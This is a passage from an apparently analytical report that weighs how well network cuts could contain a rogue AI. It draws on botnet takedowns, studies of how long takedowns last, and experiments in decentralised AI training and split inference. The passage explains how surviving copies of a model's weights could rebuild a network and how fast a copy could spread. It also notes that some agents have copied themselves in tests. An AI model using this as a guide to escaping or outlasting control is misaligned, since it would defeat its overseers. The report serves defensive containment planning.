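Sality outlasted nearly all of these botnets. It began in 2003 as a virus, became a peer-to-peer botnet and was still running in August 2026. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, which carried out the technical part of the takedown, attributes Sality's persistence partly to its peer-to-peer network, which had no central point that could fail. The malware also attached itself to ordinary program files and spread with them through shared folders and removable drives, so new infections kept appearing even when the operator did nothing.

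Sality's operator used the network to install other malicious programs. For the last eight years, the main one had replaced any cryptocurrency address a victim copied with one of the operator's own, so that the victim's payment went to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator stole at least $150,000 this way, which is little for a botnet with such a history but perhaps enough for one person whose network needed almost no upkeep. The operator also used Sality three times to flood websites with traffic. One target was a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the Russian invasion the day after it began.

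The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports an estimate by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that Sality had up to a million infected machines at its peak. Europol also linked more than 11 million internet addresses to the botnet over its lifetime. Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026) reports these as 11 million devices, but a single computer can have many addresses over the years. At the takedown, little more than 15,000 infected machines remained, about 1.5 per cent of the peak. Almost all of the decline therefore came before anyone cut the command channel, presumably because people replaced old computers and security software removed infections.

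On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike and its partners redirected the remaining machines' communications to systems they controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* calls this a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation. American agencies also seized domains linked to Sality, and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. These domains led to the malicious programs that the operator wanted bots to download. Without these actions, a bot that had already received its instructions could have fetched those programs even after losing contact with the operator. As with Gameover Zeus, the defenders had to deal with both the peer-to-peer network and the domains in one operation.

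Europol had supported joint work on Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly planning calls in the final weeks before the takeover. CrowdStrike researcher Tillmann Werner called it the company's most complex botnet takeover to date, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Academic researchers had tested Sality's resistance to such a takeover as early as 2013.

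The defenders also benefited because Sality did not change. CrowdStrike explains that the operator could not release a version that communicated differently without splitting the botnet, because the new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. The bots therefore behaved as they had 20 years earlier, and any weakness in their design was permanent. Sality shows that defenders can isolate the members of a decentralised network, but it is limited evidence about a rogue AI because the defenders had years to study an unchanging network.

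The operation left the malware on the machines. CrowdStrike warns that programs already installed remain active and that owners should remove them. A program that replaces payment addresses may keep doing so without further orders. Sality also spread through infected files without the operator's help, and the partners have not said that this has stopped. The takedown degraded Sality by ending the operator's ability to give it new tasks, but it did not eradicate it and may not have contained it. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines and alert their owners.

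The authorities announced no arrest and did not name the operator, who CrowdStrike believes is in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. CrowdStrike considers the botnet beyond recovery, according to Kapko, while The Record says it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild it or develop a replacement. Both could be right, because an operator who has permanently lost 15,000 machines can still infect others. No report of a return had surfaced by early December 2026, three months after the operation. This is only mildly reassuring, since Danabot took six months to reappear and Emotet took ten.

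### Channels, arrests and clean-up compared

Some takedowns may have lasted longer because defenders closed every channel at once, police caught the operator, or someone cleaned the infected machines. In the table, charges without an arrest do not count as catching the operator.

| Takedown | Every channel closed at once? | Operator caught? | Machines cleaned? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
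| McColo, 2008 | No | No | No | Spam recovered within months |
| Conficker, 2009 | Almost | No | Mostly not | Authors never made full use of the network |
| Kelihos, 2011 and 2012 | Yes | No | Mostly not | A new version each time |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Yes | No | Partly | A much smaller successor |
| Kelihos, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No new version |
| Emotet, 2021 | Yes | Not the leaders | Yes | Return after ten months |
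| Glupteba, 2021 | No | No | Mostly not | Return after six months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Small campaign after four months; group used other tools |
| Danabot, 2025 | For a time | No | Mostly not | Return after six months |
| Lumma, 2025 | No | No | Mostly not | Near-full recovery within about two months |
| Aisuru, March 2026 | No | Unclear | No | Return at a third of its former activity |
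| Kimwolf, March 2026 | No | One suspect | No | Still active in July |
| Sality, August 2026 | Yes | No | Not yet | No known return after three months |

Closing every channel has the clearest effect, but mainly in the first days or weeks. Where defenders left a channel open, operators could use it to recover the machines they already had. Srizbi's operators did so within about two weeks, and Kimwolf's within hours. Where defenders closed every channel, the operators had to start again with other machines, which took the Emotet group most of a year but took Kelihos's operators only days in 2012.

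Cleaning the machines makes them useless to the old operator and to anyone else who might take them over. It also spares defenders the daily work that Conficker required. Cleaning did not stop the people behind Emotet and Qakbot, who still had their software, skills and customers. A cleaned household device can also be infected again if it still has the same weakness.

Arrests come closest to explaining which takedowns lasted. Kelihos came back repeatedly until police caught its operator, and most of the groups that returned had leaders who were still free. But Gameover Zeus never recovered its former size even though its alleged leader stayed free, and Kimwolf remained active after an arrest. The table cannot show how much each measure contributed, because there are so few cases and thorough operations often combined several measures. It also counts very different outcomes as returns. Aisuru,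 for example, came back at a third of its former activity, which was still a considerable benefit to the people it would otherwise have attacked.

The importance of arrests complicates any comparison with a rogue AI. A botnet's operator works outside the botnet, so the operator can still rebuild it after defenders isolate the bots. A rogue AI might have no human operator, but if its complete copies could do an operator's work themselves, any copy that defenders failed to isolate could rebuild the network, as an operator who escaped arrest could. In one way, an AI could be easier to eliminate. The Emotet group could start again after the clean-up because it still had the program, whereas an AI could not restart if defenders removed every copy of its weights and nobody outside had kept one.

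## What measurement studies of takedowns found

Individual takedowns are hard to compare because each involved a different botnet and the defenders reported different things about it. Several research groups have instead applied one method to many botnets, or tracked one measure for months before and after a takedown. Most found small or short-lived effects, but one concluded that the great majority of the botnets it examined would be fairly easy to disable.

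### A graph model and tests on live botnets

In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues modelled peer-to-peer botnets as graphs and tried ways of disrupting the four families they knew to be active in late 2012: Kelihos, Sality, ZeroAccess and the Zeus variant usually called Gameover Zeus.

In the model, each node is an infected machine, or bot, and a link runs from one bot to another if the first has the second's address in its contact list. Links have a direction because the second bot may not have the first's address. Some bots accept incoming connections, but those behind a home router or firewall can only connect to other bots by making contact first. Defenders disrupt the network by changing the contact lists. They can partition it by removing every link between two groups of bots, or sinkhole it by replacing links until each bot's list contains at least one of the defenders'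 machines and no bots it could reach.

Both methods require defenders to find the bots, which proved difficult. The researchers counted bots by querying each one for its contacts, and by placing their own machines in the network and waiting for bots to contact them. In one day on the larger of two Sality networks, querying found 22,351 internet addresses, while the researchers' machines recorded 912,090. A map based on querying alone would have missed about 98 per cent of the addresses that contacted those machines. The population also kept changing, with up to 25,000 new Zeus infections a day. Network theory's predictions about removing hubs assume an accurate map, but these figures show that a reasonable attempt at one can be very inaccurate.

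Rossow and colleagues then built prototypes of sinkholing attacks and tried them on the live botnets.

| Botnet | Could the researchers isolate its bots? | Fallback channel | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Yes | Yes, but unused while the sinkhole kept answering | Relatively easy to sinkhole, but needs constant tracking |
| ZeroAccess | Yes, at least those that accepted contact | None found | Likely to succeed over time |
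| Zeus | With difficulty | Yes | Temporary success unless defenders also close the fallback |
| Sality | Only some of them | None found | "Extremely resilient" |

Later events support two of these judgements. The researchers said a lasting operation against Zeus would have to deal with its peer-to-peer network and its domain names together. The 2014 takedown did so, and the botnet never recovered its former size. Sality lasted until August 2026, when CrowdStrike, the employer of one of the researchers, sinkholed what little remained of it.

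ZeroAccess shows that a botnet's age is poor evidence of its resilience. It was one of the longest-surviving peer-to-peer botnets in the study, but nobody had yet sinkholed it, and the researchers found that doing so would be fairly simple.

### Partition as a last resort

Rossow and colleagues thought defenders should partition a whole botnet only as a last resort, and they did not try it themselves. Defenders can hardly reach bots that have lost all their contacts, so they can't reverse the partition or try another approach. They also can no longer see which machines are infected. A sinkhole, by contrast, records which machines contact it and when, which helps people find and clean them. Partition's one advantage is that it gives the operator nothing to attack. A sinkhole stands out because so many bots contact it, and an operator who notices it may fight back.

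The researchers therefore tested partition only on single machines, and they isolated a machine in every botnet they tried. Bots that accepted contact from outside soon reconnected, because other bots still had their addresses. Bots behind a router or firewall could stay cut off permanently unless a fallback channel reconnected them. The researchers concluded that a partition might fail unless it isolated every bot.

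These tests measured the self-repair that the threshold formula leaves out. The researchers also collected addresses by asking bots for their contacts, and between 60 and 87 per cent of those addresses belonged to machines behind routers, firewalls or similar barriers. A partition might therefore leave most of a botnet cut off while a well-connected minority recovered, but the researchers could not confirm this by testing one machine at a time.

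Unlike cutting cables, this form of partition leaves the physical network intact and removes the bots from one another's contact lists. After a physical cut, the machines would still have those lists and could resume contact once someone restored the links, so the warning that partition is hard to reverse doesn't apply. The warning about losing sight of the machines applies in part, because defenders could inspect only the machines on their own side of the cut.

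### The study of 45 botnets

Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), judged that 42 of the 45 active botnets they examined could probably be disabled through domain names alone. This suggests that most botnets are easier to disable than Zeus and Sality.

The researchers started from domain names that each botnet was known to use. They then used records from a large North American internet provider to find other names that had pointed to the same servers. They also ran the botnets' malware in a laboratory, made its usual servers appear unavailable and watched what it did next. Some programs kept trying the same addresses, some turned to a limited list of reserve addresses, and some kept producing new addresses for as long as they ran. The researchers' rules for telling these behaviours apart were right for 97 per cent of 595 malware samples, but they had used the same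 samples to design the rules.

Of the 45 botnets, 25 had no fallback. Another 17 had a fixed list of reserve domain names, which defenders could find in advance and block in the same operation. Only three had fallbacks that were harder to counter: two could generate new domain names, and one could switch to a peer-to-peer network. Botnets that resist takedowns for years seem to be exceptions, at least among those that depend on domain names.

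That condition matters because the sample came from a security company's list of botnets with known domain names, which was unlikely to include botnets that made little use of domain names. The result is also a prediction, since nobody took down the 42 botnets to see whether they stayed down.

Nadji and colleagues also reviewed three real takedowns, using how often computers looked up a botnet's domain names as a rough measure of its size. Lookups of the targeted Kelihos domains stopped on the day of the 2011 takedown, so by this measure the operation worked. But the malware had a peer-to-peer fallback, which the researchers thought might have helped Kelihos return. In a 2012 operation against the Nitol botnet, Microsoft took control of 3322.org, a domain with many subdomains, and blocked the subdomains it considered malicious. Domains that the researchers could link to malware on related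 servers drew nearly 14 times as many lookups a day as the ones Microsoft had blocked.

Defenders could avoid such gaps by blocking every domain that shared a server with the botnet, but this would harm many bystanders. In the three cases, only 3 to 22 per cent of those domains met the researchers' rough standard for being malicious.

### Spam after twelve takedowns

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015), by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, contains the best-known estimate of how long the effects of takedowns last. The researchers used a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had ever published or used, so anything sent there was almost certainly spam. Over ten years it received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million IP addresses. The researchers traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and calculated what share of each provider's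 customers sent spam each week.

This share could change several hundredfold in a week for a single provider, so a simple comparison of before and after would have been unreliable. Edwards and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted each week's figure from the previous week's and from factors such as national income. They then estimated how far the figure departed from the prediction in the week of a takedown and in each of the next six weeks. Because the model works with logarithms, the weekly effects can be added together:

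total change = e^(sum of the weekly effects) − 1

If a takedown has an effect of −0.20 in its first week and +0.05 in each of the following six, spam falls by 18 per cent in the first week. But the effects over the whole period sum to +0.10, so spam ends up about 10 per cent higher than the model would have predicted without the takedown.

Six of the twelve takedowns in the study reduced spam in the first week. Only two of these six still showed a reduction over the full period.

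| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cutting communications | −17% | +45% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20% | −14% |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Cutting communications | −7% | +14% |
| Grum, 2012 | Cutting communications | −11% | +49% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cutting communications | −22% | +114% |

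A third takedown, of the Waledac botnet, had no clear effect in the first week but produced a 3.5 per cent reduction over six weeks. The researchers found no significant effect from any takedown after that point, which is the source of the claim that takedowns work for six weeks at most.

In the two most successful cases, police or companies physically seized the botnet's servers. Edwards and colleagues did not conclude that seizure caused the better results, and two cases would be too few to show it. The Bredolab figure also includes the effect of a large spam business closing voluntarily four weeks before the takedown, because the model could not separate the two effects.

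The increases in the table need even more caution. It is hard to see how taking down Virut could have doubled the world's spam, and something else that happened in the same weeks may explain the increase. The McColo figure also conflicts with other measurements, which showed spam taking months to recover. All the data came from one trap, and the researchers acknowledged that it might reflect only a few unsophisticated groups of spammers. The general pattern of a quick drop and a quick recovery is more credible than the size of any one change.

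Worldwide figures also hid large regional differences. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, spam had fallen considerably in South America and risen almost everywhere else. After the Bredolab takedown, it nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that operators who lose machines in one region may look for new ones elsewhere. Spam declined greatly after 2010, but they attribute this mainly to other measures, such as better filters and pressure on the banks that processed spammers' payments. They also object to Nadji and colleagues' preference for domain-name takedowns, because a two-week study may end before operators have set up new channels.

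### Malware operations and attack services

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations for a year to see how their operators responded to takedowns. The study used download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec, sampled one day a week from October 2015.

The operators of Dridex, malware that stole banking details, used a growing number of servers throughout a 60-day sinkholing operation and for almost three months afterwards. Dorkbot, a worm that installed other malware, declined only briefly after authorities sinkholed it and seized servers. Upatre, a program that installed the banking malware Dyre, declined sharply after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators, and later moved to a different set of servers.

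Ife and colleagues saw the sharp declines of Dorkbot and Upatre as consistent with Edwards and colleagues' finding on seizures. But Dorkbot recovered quickly, so it is weak evidence of a lasting benefit. The Dridex result is also ambiguous. Dridex's operators may have retaliated or prepared in advance, or the defenders may have sinkholed the servers that controlled the bots, while the study counted the servers that delivered the malware. Ife and colleagues had few details about any of the takedowns and say they could only speculate about causes.

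The most thorough recent study, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), examines takedowns of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a customer's chosen target with traffic for a few dollars. In December 2022 authorities seized the domains of 48 such services, about half of those operating. In May 2023 they seized the domains of 11 services, including nine that had returned after the first operation. The researchers, who had helped police identify the largest services, recorded visits to the seized domains and compared four independent datasets on attacks.

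After the first operation, 25 of the 48 services returned, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. After the second, all 11 services returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks barely changed. The new sites drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors than the old ones, but the number of attacks still recovered, probably because customers found other services. Two large services that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks had survived both operations.

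Even the first fall may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas and two of the four datasets showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no takedown. An earlier operation, in December 2018, had a similar outcome. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used data from a major internet exchange point and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic. Authorities were still acting against such services in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

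Vu and colleagues did find that some operators left the business and that users had become more afraid of arrest. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, argues that police should aim to keep the market unstable rather than destroy it in one operation. By that standard, repeated seizures may be worthwhile even if the effects of each one wear off. The standard would be much too low for a rogue AI that could do serious harm in the weeks between cuts.

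### Why fallback channels matter so much

A fallback channel may be a list of reserve servers, a supply of new domain names, direct contact between bots, or another malicious program on the same machine that can download instructions. In each case, the bot has information about the second route before it loses the first, so the operator doesn't need to send it directions after a successful cut, when that would be impossible.

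The largest botnet hosted at McColo was badly prepared in this respect. According to eWeek, Matt Sergeant of the email security company MessageLabs said that this and the botnet's size made the McColo shutdown the most effective of its kind. Botnet operators seem to have learned from the shutdown. When a Latvian host linked to the Cutwail botnet went offline in 2009, spam fell by 38 per cent but recovered in three days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009).

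When a botnet has fallback channels, defenders have to close every channel at once. If they have a 90 per cent chance of closing any one channel, and success with one doesn't affect the others, they have only a 73 per cent chance of closing all three channels of a botnet that has three. In practice the chance is probably lower, because defenders may not know that a channel exists until the bots start to use it.

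Bots often turn to a fallback because the cut leaves them without replies, which gives sinkholing an advantage over simply blocking traffic. Kelihos bots did not look for another route as long as a sinkhole kept answering them, so the defenders did not have to close the fallback to keep the bots from using it.

Sality and ZeroAccess both lacked a fallback channel, yet Sality was the hardest of the four peer-to-peer botnets to disrupt and ZeroAccess was fairly easy. Fallback channels therefore cannot explain every outcome. They determine whether bots stay isolated, but the difficulty of isolating them depends on the design of the main network.

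All of these fallback channels need a working path across the internet. A takedown closes particular addresses and leaves the rest of the internet running, so a bot with another address to try can usually reach it. The best argument for a complete physical partition over an ordinary takedown is that it would block every channel that crossed the cut, including those the defenders did not know about.

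### Which botnets the studies could see

All these studies cover botnets that somebody had already found. Ife and colleagues warn that the features that lead defenders to target a botnet may also affect how it responds to a takedown, so the results may not apply to botnets nobody has targeted.

The bias could work in either direction. Botnets that hide well may never enter the record, which would make defenders look more successful than they are. But defenders also tend to choose large botnets that have already survived for years. Small botnets that collapsed after losing a single server attract little attention, and leaving them out makes botnets look more resilient than they are. The study of 45 botnets, which did not select for famous or long-lived cases, gave by far the most optimistic result for defenders, which suggests the second effect is substantial.

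Even botnets with a common origin can differ greatly. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) measured Hajime and Mozi, two peer-to-peer botnets descended from the same malware, for more than eight months. Only 0.8 per cent of the internet addresses found appeared in both botnets, and the bots differed in how long they lasted and how reliably they responded. The researchers concluded that nobody can understand such botnets by studying just one. A rogue AI would differ from every botnet in these studies far more than Hajime differs from Mozi, so the studies' takedown success rates cannot be used to estimate the chance of stopping one.

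## Experiments in training and running AI models across many machines

A bot that loses its command channel can keep carrying out its last orders. For a distributed AI system, the effect of losing contact between machines depends on what they were exchanging. Engineers have measured much of this effect while trying to train and run models on computers scattered across the internet. Their experiments show how slow links and missing machines affect this work, but a deliberate cut is a more severe problem.

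### Why machines exchange updates during training

A model's weights are billions of numbers called parameters. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each round of adjustment is called a step, and a large model needs tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. When several sites train copies of one model on different text, the copies differ after a single step, so the sites average their adjustments before continuing. Without this averaging, they would produce several models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

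The averaging involves a lot of data. If a model has 10 billion parameters and the adjustment to each takes up 2 bytes, one exchange is 20 gigabytes. That takes 0.4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, a speed found inside data centres, and about 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection. If the sites exchanged data after every step, 100,000 steps would require about 11 hours of transfers in the data centre and five years over the home connections. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, does a similar calculation for a model with 671 billion parameters and a typical home upload speed, and gets 5,000 years.

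The sites can avoid most of this delay by exchanging data less often. If they exchange data once every 500 steps, the 27-minute transfer averages about 3 seconds per step, and transfers take less than four days over the whole run.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can still learn well when the groups of machines training it rarely exchange data. In this method, short for "distributed low-communication", each group trains alone for many steps and then combines its accumulated changes with those of the other groups. With eight groups, the method performed as well as training with an exchange at every step, while sending 500 times less data. It also still worked when machines became unavailable partway through training. Much of the later work on training over the internet builds on DiLoCo.

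The method becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

A brief network cut is also less effective when sites exchange data infrequently. Training stalls within seconds of a link failing if sites exchange data at every step, but if they train independently for half an hour at a time, a ten-minute cut may fall between two exchanges and have no effect.

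### Training runs on the open internet

Several companies have used such methods to train language models over ordinary internet connections. The table lists four of the largest runs. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The computation figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, except the Pluralis-8B figure, which its developers measured.

| Run | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
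|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved sites |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved sites |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large training run now needs little contact between sites. The paper reports that each site trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the machines were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a run by the company Prime Intellect, the sites trained alone for about 38 minutes and then needed more than 8 minutes for an exchange, although the model was only a seventh of the size.

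Sites joined and left throughout the training of Covenant-72B, and at least 70 took part at some point. About 24 were submitting work at any given time, but at most 20 could contribute to any one exchange, so a spare site could quickly replace one that dropped out. The average exchange included 16.9 sites. Participation was still low enough that the developers had to extend the training schedule to get through the planned amount of text.

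Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in conventional data centres on nearly twice as much text. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Covenant-72B would fare against the best models of 2026. A run can also finish without producing a useful model. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. It scored 24 per cent, about the same as guessing, while Covenant-72B scored 67 per cent.

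Pluralis-8B was a harder test of reliability because most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines helped train the model over 40 days in May and June 2026. About 60 took part at a time, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The run processed about 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a comparable data centre would have.

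The developer, Pluralis Research, divided the model into seven consecutive parts, and each machine in this run held only one. Several machines held each part, so the others could usually take over when one left. But every piece of text had to pass through all seven parts, so the slowest part set the pace for the whole run. When one part lost a large share of its computing power, the whole run slowed until that part recovered.

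About two-thirds of the way through training, a large group of contributors left at once. The model's errors rose briefly, then returned to their earlier trend within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening. In trials with a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that learning suffered only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered fully once the failing machines were removed.

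Conventional training is more easily disrupted. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. In such a run, one failed chip can hold up all the others until software restarts the job from a saved version.

Large developers have their own reasons to make training tolerate missing machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compared a descendant of DiLoCo with a conventional method that could also continue after losing machines. Both trained a model with 5 billion parameters. The tests included the failure rate of a system with 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds. The two methods produced equally good models, but the conventional one needed roughly 100 times as much bandwidth and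 lost far more working time when failures were frequent.

Experiments with larger models are less complete. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reports that a method called DiLoCoX was used to train a 107-billion-parameter model on 20 machines with eight chips each. The model's error score was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for conventional training. The developers didn't disclose how much text they trained it on, and according to the newsletter it is likely to be significantly undertrained. The trial showed that the method runs at this scale, but not that it produces a good model.

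Training after the main phase can tolerate even less communication between machines. Developers often improve a model by having it write many answers, scoring them automatically and adjusting the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. The machines that write the answers can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they need not wait for every update. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way. Prime Intellect then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, which suggests that the company still found some advantage in having the machines together.

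### What a partition would do to a training run

None of these experiments split a training run into two disconnected groups of machines. When a few machines leave, the rest still form one group and continue to train one model. After a partition, both sides might have enough machines to continue, and each would then train its own version. The machines could wait for the link to return and lose time, or continue training and let the versions diverge. This is an example of the tradeoff between consistency and availability that Gilbert and Lynch described.

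Merging the versions afterwards could be difficult. In the Pluralis run, a contributor that joined with out-of-date weights had to receive the other machines' averages for 400 steps, then complete another 100 practice steps before its own work counted. This procedure assumes that newcomers can copy a single up-to-date version. After a long partition, both versions would have changed through separate training, and the published runs offer no evidence on how well they could be combined.

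If the network split, both sides could continue only if each had everything the run depended on, and the largest runs depended on central services. In Covenant-72B, the sites exchanged their updates through a commercial cloud storage service. A program called a validator scored the updates and chose which ones to include. A blockchain, a public record kept on many computers, coordinated the participants. A site that could reach every other site but not the storage service or the validator could not have taken part in the next exchange.

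Pluralis-8B was even more centralised. The company's own machines held the first and last of the seven parts, combined the contributors' weights and saved the state of the run. A single admission service decided who could join and issued short-lived credentials, so the company could exclude a machine by not renewing them. Contributors' machines also stopped working on the run if they lost contact with the others or could not find out how far it had progressed. Splitting the network would therefore have ended training on any side without the company's machines. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope later ones will need no central orchestration.

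In both cases, whoever ran the central services could have halted the training without cutting any links between sites. This works only while those people are able and willing to do it. It would not work against a rogue AI training on its own machines and services, but nobody has yet demonstrated a run of this size without any central services.

Even a partial cut could harm a run by slowing the remaining connections. Pluralis admitted only machines with a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. In the company's simulations, slower connections caused more averaging rounds to fail. If a cut forced traffic onto long or crowded detours, some machines might no longer meet these requirements, even if they could still reach the others.

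Whether a site can still run a model after its network connections are cut depends on how the developers divided the model. Every site training Covenant-72B held a full copy. A cut would have ended the joint training, but each site could still have run the partly trained model on its own. A contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one of the model's seven parts and could not have run the model alone. Interrupting the training of a replicated model therefore limits how capable it becomes but does not disable the copies that already exist.

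### How far internet training is from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

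Epoch AI doubts that training over the internet will catch up with training in frontier data centres this decade. It concludes that limited bandwidth probably won't prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, and that assembling enough chips is the harder problem. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a frontier data centre. To judge how far such networks could grow, it compared them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, and with the computers that maintain Bitcoin. These comparisons suggested that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, so their eventual scale is very uncertain.

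The runs published in 2026 show no sign that the gap is closing early. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs completed before them used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B falls within that range, and Pluralis-8B used about half as much computation as INTELLECT-1. Larger runs may be under way, and better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same computation. But on present evidence, a rogue AI that had to train a frontier model from scratch on scattered machines would be attempting something that companies with willing participants have not come close to doing.

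Leading developers are also spreading their own training over several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects on the open internet and says that developers have already trained several frontier models by combining data centres. One motive is electricity, because several smaller data centres in different regions could together draw on more spare power than any single site has. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* quotes the head of America's largest utility, who said that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work".

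Dedicated fibre-optic cables can connect such data centres, so cutting the public internet might not affect their training at all. Cutting the dedicated cables would affect it, but the company that owns the sites can already stop the run. Cutting them would therefore matter only if the company had lost control of its machines.

### One model split across machines

Running a model requires moving much less data between machines than training it does, but the data has to arrive without delay. A language model consists of layers, and its input passes through them in order. If eight machines each hold some of the layers, the first passes its results to the second, and so on to the last, which produces one token. The model needs that token before it can start the next, so each new token requires another pass through all eight machines.

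When a model runs across many machines, the distance between them slows it more than the amount of data they exchange. If the model represents each token with 5,120 numbers of 2 bytes, each machine passes on about 10 kilobytes per token, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transmit in less than a thousandth of a second. But if every token requires 8 hops between machines and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the hops add up to 400 milliseconds, and the model can produce at most 2.5 tokens a second. An answer of 500 words, or about 650 tokens, would take more than four minutes, even if the computing itself took no time.

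*Petals* (2022) described an early system in which volunteers each hosted some of the layers of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Before a session began, the user's computer had to find a chain of servers that together held every layer. The servers also stored intermediate results from earlier in the conversation, so losing a server meant losing the results it held as well as its part of the model. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the speed of Petals as about one token per second.

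The same 2026 paper mentions two later systems that split models. Exo lets people pool different consumer devices, and EdgeShard calculates how best to divide a model between small devices and cloud servers. The paper's own system involves only a local machine that the user trusts and a cloud server that the user does not. It also uses speculative decoding, in which a quicker method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. When the guesses are right, one round trip between the two machines produces several tokens.

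Slow output matters less when nobody is waiting for a particular answer. Prime Intellect split models across machines for SYNTHETIC-2, a project that generated training data, according to Epoch AI. A chain of machines can work on many texts at once, each machine handling a different one, so its total output can be much higher than the speed of a single answer suggests. An AI that has to react quickly to defenders would gain little from the higher total output.

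Cutting the network in two would disable a model split across machines more completely than it would disable any training run. If each of the eight machines had an even chance of being on either side of the cut, all eight would end up on the same side only once in 128 times. Otherwise, neither side would have the whole model, and output would stop until the link returned or someone supplied the missing layers. If the cut were incomplete and detours lengthened each hop from 50 to 150 milliseconds, output would fall from 2.5 tokens a second to less than one.

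### Complete copies

People have little reason to split a model over the internet if one machine can hold all of it, and large servers can hold very large models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, a common way to save space that reduces accuracy somewhat. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, which is enough for the parameters and leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

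Cutting the connections between sites does not stop a copy that runs on a single server, because the server's chips exchange data over connections inside the same box. The copy can also keep using any files and programs on its side of the cut.

Some leading models are harder to fit. Amazon Ergo, an American model with 1.1 trillion parameters, would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1.4 terabytes, so it would have to run on several such servers or on a newer one with more memory.

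A cut would still keep a copy from spreading to machines on the other side. A 500-gigabyte copy takes about 11 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, so defenders could stop it by cutting the connection within that time. Over the fast links between data centres, the same transfer could take minutes or seconds. A complete copy of a large model also needs a server that few households own, whereas botnet malware is much smaller and can run on almost any computer.

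In controlled tests, some AI agents have copied themselves to other machines, but this does not show that an agent could keep spreading against active defenders.

### How capable the available copies are

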